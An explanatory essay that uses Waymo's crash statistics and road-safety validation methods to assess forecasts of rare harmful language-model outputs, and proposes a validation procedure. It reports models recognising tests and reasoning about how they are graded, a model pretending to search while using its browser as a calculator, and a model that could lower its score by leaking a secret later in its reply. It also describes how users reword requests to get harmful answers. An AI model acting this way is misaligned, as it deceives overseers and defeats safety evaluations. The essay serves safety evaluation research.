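Waymo reports that its robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, about 200 times as far as Google's test fleet had driven by 2015. The robotaxis drove in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares their crash rates with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas.

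| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Rate per million miles (95% interval) | Human rate per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 13 | 0.05 (0.03 to 0.08) | 1.06 | 95% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 (0.002 to 0.03) | 0.21 | 95% |

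The counts follow from the rates and percentage reductions that Waymo publishes, and the intervals use the same exact Poisson method as Waymo's charts.

Waymo's cars have now had enough injury and airbag crashes for their rates to be estimated directly. The 80 crashes with an airbag deployment give a rate accurate to within about 25%. The three serious crashes are enough to show that Waymo does better than human drivers, who would have had about 58 over the same distance, but the true rate could still lie anywhere within a 14-fold range. Forecasts of one serious crash and of eight would both be consistent with the record.

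Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. As a rough estimate, Waymo would have had six fatal crashes by June 2026 at that rate. Any fatal crashes should be among its three serious crashes, unless the police report was unavailable. If all three were fatal, the difference from six could easily be chance, but if only one was, the probability of one or fewer at the human rate would be about 2%.

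At least one person has died in a crash involving a driverless Waymo. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025) relays local reports that a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo, and that another car hit the rider less than a second later and drove off. Waymo said its car had been yielding to a pedestrian. The company counts crashes regardless of fault, so a forecast of its crash rate has to include crashes caused by other people's mistakes as well as the software's.

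### Two benchmarks for human drivers

In an independent study, Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with human drivers using crash reports that companies sent to the federal regulator from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies then had to report almost any contact, so the reports include incidents that no ordinary driver would mention to the police, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. The researchers excluded about a quarter of the 977 incidents, for example because a human was driving. They read the descriptions of the other 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159.

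Driverless Waymos had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The ratio is 0.32, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.40. The judgement is subjective, but the researchers counted every "maybe" against the automated vehicles.

Teoh and colleagues' 81% reduction in injury crashes is almost the same as Waymo's 82%, but their benchmarks for human drivers are very different. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues use 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo uses 6.71. Waymo adjusts its figure for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report, but this raises it by a factor of only about 1.5. Most of the remaining difference is probably because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars do most of their driving.

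A near-miss forecast can avoid this problem because it predicts the vehicle's own crash rate without a human benchmark. The forecaster still has to define a crash. Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles includes alleged minor injuries, while Teoh and colleagues' stricter definition gives 0.28 over the earlier period. The forecaster must also choose between counting crashes and counting crashed vehicles. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle.

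Airbag deployments are probably the best outcome for testing forecasts, because airbags deploy whether or not the car is empty. Nobody was on board in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes, so there were fewer people who could be injured.

No comparable test is possible for other companies. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Cruise had 41 driverless crashes that might have warranted a police report, but without its mileage, nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate.

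### A test for near-miss forecasts

No published study appears to have forecast a driverless fleet's crash rate from its near misses and then checked the forecast. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) comes close. It fits an extreme value distribution to near misses in Waymo's sensor recordings, using the lowest time-to-collision (TTC) for each pair of vehicles, with covariates that include acceleration and steering angle. Salah and colleagues describe later work that covers six networks of main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. These studies estimate the risk on a stretch of road, whoever is driving, so Waymo's crash record can't confirm or refute them.

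A suitable test would forecast the crash rate from the near misses in Waymo's early driverless miles and compare the forecast with the crashes in later miles. The analysts would have to fix the measure, threshold, crash boundary and type of curve before looking at those crashes. They would also need a measure of severity, such as Delta-V, to predict airbag deployments instead of every slight contact. Contacts are a poor target because the federal regulator raised its reporting threshold in June 2025, so later reports leave out some minor bumps that earlier ones included. In 41% of Waymo's reported crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph.

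The forecast should also be more accurate than simply assuming that the early crash rate will continue. Waymo's explanation of its statistics uses a total of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles. At that rate, the fleet would have had another 96 in the next 200.2 million miles, but it had 46. That gap is too large to be due to chance. Better software may explain it, or a change in where the cars drove or how Waymo counted crashes. Near misses from the first 71.1 million miles would also be a weak basis for a forecast, since they came from older software. The fairest test would use near misses and crashes from a single software release, but Waymo pools its releases because splitting the miles would make the results less precise.

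A forecast would be less likely to pass by luck if it were checked against the count for each crash type rather than the total. At the human rate, Waymo would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections and 169 rear-end injury crashes. It actually had 15 and 88, respectively. An analyst who cut every human figure by 82% would get the total right but forecast 72 intersection crashes, nearly five times the actual number.

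The crash types also show which near misses the forecast needs. Teoh and colleagues found 15 crashes in which a driverless Waymo and one other vehicle collided front to rear, and the Waymo was struck in 13 of them. The Volvo field test calculated the brake threat number (BTN) only for encounters in which the test car was closing on a vehicle ahead. A forecast based on those encounters would cover just two of the 64 crashes in Teoh and colleagues' study. To cover the 13 in which the Waymo was struck, an analyst would need the same measurements for the vehicles behind the automated car.

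Some types of crash are still too rare for a useful comparison. Waymo had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, which is consistent with an expected number from about three to 14. Regulators act without waiting for larger numbers. NHTSA (2026), the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation into a system installed in an estimated 3,067 vehicles after a Waymo hit a child near a school in January 2026.

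The crash data needed for the test are already public. Waymo publishes the miles driven in each area and a list of crashes, with their outcomes and reference numbers that match the crashes to federal reports. Those reports describe what happened, though companies redact parts of them. Waymo also published a version of the comparison that runs to December 2025, so an analyst can subtract its totals from those through June 2026 to get figures for the first half of 2026.

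Waymo's full record of near misses is not public. The sensor recordings it has released for research are only samples, and a forecast of crashes per mile requires a full count of near misses over a known distance. Waymo could run the test itself or give an outside team its early data. But the crash totals are already known, so readers would have to trust that whoever ran the test hadn't adjusted the model to match them. A forecast for miles not yet driven would remove that doubt. At current rates, the next 100 million miles should bring about 30 airbag crashes, enough to expose a forecast that was half or double the true rate.

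### Importance sampling

For some time, deaths will remain too rare for this kind of check. Waymo has gathered some evidence about them by putting its software in place of the human drivers in simulations of reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but because all of the crashes began with a human mistake, they can't show how often the software would cause a fatal crash that a person would not.

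To estimate that, an engineer has to simulate ordinary traffic and wait for the software to fail, which is nearly as slow as real driving if the software is good. Importance sampling speeds this up by making dangerous scenarios much more common in the simulation than they are on the road. Each simulated crash then counts for less, according to the weight

weight = probability of the scenario on the road ÷ probability of the scenario in the simulation.

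Suppose that one cut-in in 10,000 is very sharp, and that an automated vehicle crashes in 2% of the sharp ones and never in the others. Its true crash rate is 0.0001 × 0.02, or two per million cut-ins. An engineer who simulated cut-ins at their natural frequency would need 50 million of them to see 100 crashes. If half of the simulated cut-ins are sharp instead, 10,000 runs will include 5,000 sharp ones and about 100 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is

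100 × 0.0002 / 10,000 = 0.000002,

which is again two per million, from one 5,000th of the runs.

The engineer doesn't have to fit a curve or assume that near misses and crashes have the same causes. But they do have to know how common each scenario is on the road, because any error in those frequencies carries over to the weights. If sharp cut-ins are twice as common as assumed, the true rate of crashes from them is twice the estimate.

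Engineers must also have some idea of which cut-ins are dangerous. Suppose a software fault causes a crash in one ordinary cut-in in 100,000. The true rate is now 12 per million cut-ins. The 5,000 ordinary cut-ins in the simulation have a 95% chance of containing no such crash, in which case the estimate is still about two per million, a sixth of the true rate. If they contain one, its weight is about 2 and the estimate jumps to about 200 per million. The method is right on average, but nearly every engineer who used it would conclude that the vehicle was much safer than it is.

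Choosing the scenarios by hand is therefore risky, especially in traffic with many vehicles, where danger can build up over several seconds. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a computer to decide when surrounding vehicles should do something dangerous. They removed uneventful driving from its training data so that it learned only from moments that affected safety. Their method estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than simulating ordinary traffic. At 1,000 times faster, a simulation equivalent to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles would take 275,000 miles.

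### Subset simulation

Subset simulation doesn't require the engineer to know in advance which scenarios are dangerous. It finds them in stages, using a surrogate measure to rank scenarios by how close each came to a crash. Åsljung describes the steps:

1. Simulate a batch of scenarios drawn at their natural frequency, and keep a fixed share, say the closest tenth.
2. Make small random changes to the scenarios in that tenth, such as a slightly shorter gap or a faster cut-in. Accept a changed scenario only if it is at least as close to a crash as the limit for the group. Otherwise, count the old one again.
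3. When the batch is back to full size, keep the closest tenth of it, and repeat until a good share of the batch are crashes.

Each stage has a probability large enough to estimate from a modest number of runs, and multiplying them gives the probability of a crash. With batches of 1,000, suppose the engineer keeps the closest tenth four times and then finds 200 crashes in the last batch. The estimate is

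0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.00002,

or one crash in 50,000 scenarios. It takes 1,000 runs for the first batch and 900 new ones for each of the next four, 4,600 in all. Under ideal conditions the standard error would be about 20%, and ordinary simulation would need 1.25 million runs to do as well. The real saving is smaller, because each changed scenario resembles the one it came from and so adds less information than a fresh one.

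Åsljung tried this on adaptive cruise control in simulated cut-ins, using several surrogate measures in turn to guide the search. All gave failure rates fairly close to the simulator's actual rate. Measures based on the point where a crash becomes unavoidable, such as BTN, did slightly better. The choice of measure therefore mattered less than in the extreme value fits to the Volvo field test.

Subset simulation still depends partly on near misses. It searches for crashes by moving through scenarios that come steadily closer to one, so it works well when, for example, a slightly sharper cut-in is always slightly more dangerous. It can miss a crash that has no near misses around it. Suppose a vehicle fails to stop for a stationary lorry only when the sun is at a particular low angle. At every other angle it stops comfortably, so the search ranks those scenarios as safe and discards them. Importance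 sampling could find this fault, but only if the engineer had thought to make low sun more common in the simulation.

Both methods also reproduce the simulator's errors. They estimate the crash rate of a simulated vehicle among simulated road users, and more runs make that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the real rate. In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts*, the learned drivers had an absurd crash rate at one Leeds junction, and importance sampling would have produced the same rate in fewer runs. Perception is especially hard to simulate. A simulator that gives the software the exact position of every object would not have produced the misclassification in the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg.

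*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* reviews many ways to reduce road testing and finds serious gaps in all of them. It concludes that none can fully replace field tests.

### Testing an extreme value fit in a simulator

A simulator can be used to check the near-miss method even if it doesn't match real traffic exactly. An engineer can find the simulated vehicle's true crash rate by running the simulator for long enough, or by using importance sampling. They can then take the near misses from a short simulated field test, leave out any crashes, extrapolate to a crash rate, and compare the result with the true rate.

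In simulation, researchers can also repeat the field test as often as they like, which they cannot do on the road. Across 200 simulated field tests, about 190 of the 95% intervals should contain the true crash rate. If only 120 do, the intervals are too narrow, however well each curve fits its near misses. The same runs would also show which threshold gives the most accurate forecasts, which the Volvo engineers could not determine from 250,000 km of driving.

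Songchitruksa and Tarko drew the artificial traffic for the Indiana junctions from an extreme value curve, so their simulation was not a test of this kind. In a traffic simulator, crashes result from how the vehicles move and brake, so the tail may not follow such a curve. Åsljung's simulated trial of the fleet monitor came closer. It showed that the predictive BTN overcounted failures, an error that would be hard to find in a field test with no crashes.

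An engineer could start by checking forecasts for a vehicle that crashes often. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track in Michigan. It passed 6 of 14 tests of basic driving skills and had about three crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. At that rate, a million simulated miles would contain about 3,000 crashes, enough to estimate the true rate to within about 4%. If an extreme value fit gave the wrong rate for this system, it would be hard to trust on a safer one. An accurate forecast would be weaker evidence, because the fit extrapolates much less far when crashes are this common, so the engineer would then have to repeat the test with safer software.

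They could also plant a fault, such as making the software overlook the vehicle ahead in one encounter in 10,000, then recalculate the true crash rate and see whether the forecast rises with it. If the forecast hardly changes, the near misses carry too little information about that kind of fault, and they will know to look for it another way.

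## Applying the lessons to forecasts of rare AI behaviour

AI developers have the same problem as the makers of automated vehicles, on a larger scale. They may test a language model on a few thousand queries before release, and users may then send it billions. If one query in a million gets a dangerous answer, a test of 5,000 queries has a 99.5% chance of getting none, but a billion queries will get about a thousand.

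Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used extreme value theory to forecast such failures from a small test. Most of them work at the AI company Anthropic. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a query that it refuses 999 times may get a harmful answer the next time. The researchers therefore score each query by its elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour in question. Every query then has a value, even if none has produced a harmful answer yet, much as time-to-collision (TTC) gives a value to encounters that didn't end in a crash. They convert p to

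score = −ln(−ln p),

plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each one is, fit a straight line, and extend it to the number of queries expected after release.

On a straight line, the score rises by the same amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold. If p is written as a power of ten, the exponent then shrinks by the same fraction each time. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the tenth-highest probability is 10⁻⁶ and the highest is 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, between a one-in-100 query and a one-in-1,000 query. A line through those two points gives these forecasts:

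| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | 10⁻⁴ = 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 10^(−2.67) = 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 10^(−1.78) = 0.017 |
| 1 billion | 10^(−0.35) = 0.45 |

No query in the test got a harmful answer more than once in 10,000 tries. Among a billion queries, however, the developer would expect at least one to get a harmful answer in almost half of its tries.

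A straight line here means an exponential tail, so Jones and colleagues in effect fix the shape parameter at zero. Traffic engineers estimate this parameter from the data, and small errors in it can change their crash rates enormously. Fixing it makes the forecast more stable, but biased if the true tail is not exponential. Jones and colleagues justify the straight line partly by analogy with how a language model's prediction error falls steadily with more training. They acknowledge that extreme value theory allows two other kinds of tail.

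### How accurate the forecasts were

For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries that might get another model to reveal how to make or use the substance. They fitted lines to samples of 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared each forecast with the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of the tests, p was the probability that the model would answer with one particular harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating any responses. The table shows the average errors for forecasts that extrapolated about a hundredfold.

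| Queries used for the fit | Queries in the check | Average error, in powers of ten | As a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 2.15 | 141 |
| 200 | 20,000 | 1.84 | 69 |
| 500 | 50,000 | 1.71 | 51 |
| 1,000 | 90,000 | 1.21 | 16 |

The larger fits did much better, although the ratio between the fit and the check hardly changed. The ten highest scores out of 1,000 are more extreme than the ten highest out of 100, so they are a better guide to the tail.

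Across all the settings, the average error was a factor of about 50, but 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 2,500 on average. The method's forecasts are therefore usually fairly good but occasionally useless, and a developer can't tell in advance which ones will be useless. They were too low only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

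Jones and colleagues also forecast how many queries would have a probability above a chosen level, such as 0.5, when none of the queries used for the fit did. The average error was a factor of six to seven. They extended a third forecast, of the chance of getting at least one harmful response, to 500,000 queries. But they drew those queries repeatedly from the same 100,000, so this doesn't test anything rarer than one query in 100,000.

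A smaller experiment was closer to real use. The researchers generated at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries and counted those containing a key piece of the dangerous information. The forecasts were off by a factor of only 1.5 on average. But many of the highest probabilities were probably large already, and there is little room for a large error when the true value is close to 1. The researchers also asked a model multiple-choice questions about whether it would seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere, under 100,000 different sets of instructions. When none of the instructions used to fit the forecast had made the bad answer more likely than not, the forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.14 on average. They caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it would do in an open-ended task.

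### Later tests of the method

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on toxic messages that real people had sent to a chatbot, scoring each message by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all 11 models they tried. In one example, chosen for its large error, they fitted the line to 250 messages and forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others. The forecast was about 60 times too low, even though it extrapolated to only about eight times as many messages.

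Schwarzer and Niekum also worked out where the errors come from. Chance variation in the top scores makes the forecast too high on average, which may be why Jones and colleagues had few underestimates. A tail that bends away from the line can push the forecast in either direction. And the forecast will be too low if a rare, dangerous kind of query happens to be missing from the fit. If that kind makes up a share q of all queries, the chance that it is missing from m queries used for the fit but present among n later ones is

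(1 − q)^m × [1 − (1 − q)^n].

If a type of query makes up one in 10,000 of all queries, there is a 90% chance that it is absent from the 1,000 queries used to fit the forecast but appears at least once in a deployment of 100,000. Such queries are like the inattentive drivers in the earlier example, who caused most of the crashes but hardly appeared among the near misses.

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model so that its highest scores do follow the line. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much less likely. Lighter training on the toxic messages reduced the error by a factor of 3.2. They warn that a model may learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for instance by giving away the password later in its reply. They looked for this in 8,064 longer replies from a mid-sized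 model. It had leaked the password in 388 before training and leaked it in none afterwards. The maker of an automated vehicle could perhaps try similar training to make its near misses more informative, which nobody can do with human drivers.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling to measure p. They sampled responses from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which played the role that dangerous traffic scenarios play in driving studies, and weighted each response by how likely the real model was to produce it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than querying the real model directly.

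They then used these estimates to forecast the highest probability in a new set of queries, and report that the forecasts were reliable. The test was easy because the new set was only 2.3 times as large as the one they fitted, and the two sets shared nearly every question. Both came from a random split of 25 rewordings of each of 309 questions.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied subset simulation in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They started from random prompts and moved in stages towards prompts that produced extremely long or repetitive responses. They needed as few as 200 evaluations and no access to the model's internals. But the prompts come from a mathematical distribution, not from users, and they say the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*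 (2026) suggests using direct estimates of this kind in the method of Jones and colleagues to make its forecasts more precise.

### Scores, boundaries and causes

A continuous score is easier to interpret for a language model than for a car. An engineer can't tell from a TTC of half a second how often such an encounter ends in a crash, and so has to extrapolate to the crash boundary. An elicitation probability is itself the chance of the harmful event. If p is 0.001, then one in 1,000 responses will be harmful on average. Jones and colleagues only have to extrapolate from common queries to rare ones.

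A developer can also repeat the same query as often as they like, whereas nobody can restage a near miss with the same drivers. Angell and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, 313 harmful requests. It answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it gave only its most likely response, but 74% got at least one harmful answer when the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each. This advantage shrinks when a model works as an agent, because a single run may involve hundreds of actions and repeating it thousands of times is expensive.

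It is easier to tell whether two cars touched than whether a response was harmful, which somebody has to judge. The fixed sentence that Jones and colleagues used misses responses that give the same information in other words, and a keyword search may count a useless answer as harmful. Angell and colleagues used another language model to judge responses, but that model can be wrong too. The forecast also depends on the formula chosen to scale the score. The double logarithm has much the same role as the reciprocal that Orsini used to stretch out the shortest TTCs.

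The assumption of shared causes is doubtful in both fields. A query with a p of 0.0001 may get a harmful answer only through an unlucky choice of words, while one with a p of 0.5 may exploit a real gap in the model's training. Angell and colleagues found that an innocent-looking change of wording could move a question from one group to the other. The model Phi-4 had less than a one-in-a-million chance of answering a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes harmfully, but for one rewording the chance was 19%. AI developers can at least look for such gaps by deliberately rewording queries, which costs far less than running a test vehicle until it comes across an unfamiliar scene.

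### Models that recognise tests

A car on a public road meets the same traffic whether or not engineers are recording it, but a language model often has clues that it is being tested. In an OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from a test or from real use. It correctly identified 98.9% to 100% of the records from each kind of conventional test, and mislabelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests. Many of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions.

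A model may recognise a test when asked without behaving differently in one. But the researchers also looked for what OpenAI calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how people will grade or oversee it. This appeared in 62% to 76% of runs in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. In those tests, a monitor also judged more often that the reasoning had affected what the model did.

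The problem persists in newer models. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. METR warned that much better behaviour from a future model could be concerning, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later model, cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability, and tells readers to consider that absence alongside the findings on test recognition.

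A simple example shows how far this could distort a forecast. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 1,000 queries when it takes them to be real and once in a million when it suspects a test. If it recognises 99% of test queries, the test will show a rate of

0.01 × 0.001 + 0.99 × 0.000001 = 0.000011.

If the model mistakes 5% of real queries for tests, its rate in use will be 0.00095, which is 86 times as high. A larger test won't reveal this. A developer who fitted a forecast to 1,000 test queries and checked it on 100,000 more from the same source could find perfect agreement, because the model would have recognised both sets as tests.

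The best remedy so far is to test on real conversations. Williams and colleagues took past conversations with an older model, removed its last reply and had the new model write a replacement. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones.

### Model updates and counts after release

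Language models change even faster than the software in automated vehicles. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed 75 days later. But a developer can run a new model on old queries within days, while a carmaker has to repeat much of its test driving.

Replaying conversations has the same limit as replaying driving recordings, since a user might have reacted differently to the new model's earlier replies. Williams and colleagues avoid most of this problem by replacing only one reply. Agents are harder to replay because their work depends on files and websites that have since changed, so the researchers used another language model to imitate these. When the imitating model had access to the original code and records, a model asked to pick out the real run was right only about half the time.

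Williams and colleagues also fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes, which none of the traffic studies had done. They forecast how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 would occur in real use, and then counted how often each did. They had improved their procedure after the model's release, but without seeing those counts. Across this and earlier models, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

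The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real service, not from changes in what users asked. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though they did beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half.

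For a typical category, frequencies varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's changes to the model's instructions may explain some of this. A forecast can therefore become outdated before the model is replaced.

These counts are much larger than most crash records, but they are private. Anyone can compare Waymo's published mileage with federal crash reports, while only OpenAI can search its users' conversations. Williams and colleagues found that outsiders could make less accurate forecasts using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, with the average error rising from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

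The researchers counted misbehaviour in the simulated conversations, so the study doesn't test extrapolation. OpenAI estimates that the method can't measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Forecasts extrapolated from the tail are meant for those rarer events, so they need their own validation.

### A validation procedure

The driving studies suggest what such a validation should include. Most researchers already knew the crash counts when they chose their models, many judged success by wide intervals, and few tested the same curve on new data. A developer can avoid all three problems at a modest cost:

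1. Choose 100 behaviours, a source of queries, a score, the number of top scores to fit and a pass mark, and publish them.
2. For each behaviour, fit the line to 1,000 queries. Publish a forecast of the highest elicitation probability among 100,000 queries, with a 95% interval.
3. Score 100,000 fresh queries for each behaviour and count how many intervals contain the result.
4. Repeat the process with a different score.
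5. Repeat it after each model update.

The queries should come from real conversations wherever possible, so that the model doesn't recognise the check as a test.

Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to later work, so the developer first needs a way to calculate the interval. In the earlier example, the score rises by 0.41 for each tenfold increase in queries. A slope estimated from ten scores has a standard error of about 1/√10, or 32%, which is 0.13 here. The forecast extends the line three tenfold steps, from the tenth-highest score, a one-in-100 query, to a one-in-100,000 query, so the error grows to about 0.38. The highest score among 100,000 queries also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.23. Together these give a standard error of roughly 0.45 and a 95% interval of 0.88 either side of the forecast. As a probability, the forecast is 0.017, and the interval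 runs from 0.00005 to 0.18.

That interval is very wide, even though the calculation assumes that the tail is straight. Fitting the top 50 scores would narrow the interval to between 0.0005 and 0.11, but the line would then have to hold for queries as common as one in 20. Engineers face the same trade-off when they choose a threshold for near misses.

If the intervals are right, about 95 of the 100 should contain the result. Suppose the developer requires at least 91 to do so. A method with correct intervals would fail by chance only 2.8% of the time, while one whose intervals contain the result only 80% of the time would pass 0.2% of the time. With 20 behaviours and a pass mark of 17, the faulty method would pass 41% of the time. The 100 behaviours also need to be reasonably different from one another, because forecasts for 100 versions of the same request would tend to succeed or fail together.

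An interval from 0.00005 to 0.18 is so wide that it can easily contain the true value, so the method should also have to beat a simple alternative. The developer could assume that each behaviour's highest probability will be the same as for the previous model, and compare the average errors of the two methods. The direction of the misses also matters. If a method passes with eight misses, but the true value is above the interval in all eight, it is probably underestimating the danger. If misses were equally likely in either direction, the chance of all eight being on that side would be 1 in 256.

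The whole check takes 100 × 101,000 = 10.1 million queries. This is practical if a computer can calculate each probability directly, as it can for a fixed sentence. The second score should be closer to real harm, such as a judge's verdict on complete responses, but sampling 100 responses to every query would take about a billion responses. An option that needs far fewer responses is to forecast the total number of harmful ones, generate one response to each of the 100,000 queries, and count. If the forecast is 40, chance alone would give a count between about 28 and 52, so a count of 90 would show that the forecast was much too low. If the method passes with the fixed sentence but fails with the judge, it can forecast the sentence but not the behaviour that the developer cares about.

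After an update, the developer has to fit the new model's scores from scratch, since the old line describes a different model. A smaller check of 20 behaviours would be enough to catch a serious breakdown. If only half the intervals now contained the result, there would be a 0.1% chance of 17 or more of the 20 doing so. The smaller check could easily miss a decline to 80%, so the full check is worth repeating for major releases. The queries should be new each time, because developers often train a model on the failures they have found, and it may then do better on the old queries than on similar ones it hasn't seen.

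### Rarer events and determined users

A method that passes has forecast successfully from 1,000 queries to 100,000, a factor of 100. A developer who then fits the line to 100,000 queries and forecasts for ten billion is extending it by a factor of 100,000. Jones and colleagues expect their method to work at that scale because the line extends only a little further on a logarithmic plot. But the plot can't show whether a new kind of failure appears between 100,000 queries and ten billion.

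Suppose that one query in ten million triggers a catastrophic response. Ten billion queries would include about 1,000 of them. A set of 100,000 would have a 1% chance of including one, and all 100 sets in the check, even if they came from the same source, would have a 37% chance of including none. By the 3/n rule, ten million responses without a catastrophe would still be consistent with up to 3,000 catastrophes in ten billion. Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately oversampling dangerous conversations and correcting for it afterwards, but they note that this won't help if a new model can do things that never came up in the old conversations.

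The check also assumes that later users will ask the same kinds of things as earlier ones. Other road users nearly always try to avoid a crash, but some users of a language model try to cause a failure. They can repeat a request many times, and if p is 0.001, someone who sends it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. They can also learn from each refusal and change the wording, whereas the simulated attackers in Jones and colleagues' study didn't adapt. For Phi-4, the right rewording of the question about xenophobia reduced the expected number of attempts from about a million to five. If someone posts such a wording online, thousands of others can copy it, and a query that was one in a billion when the developer made the forecast may become common within a day.
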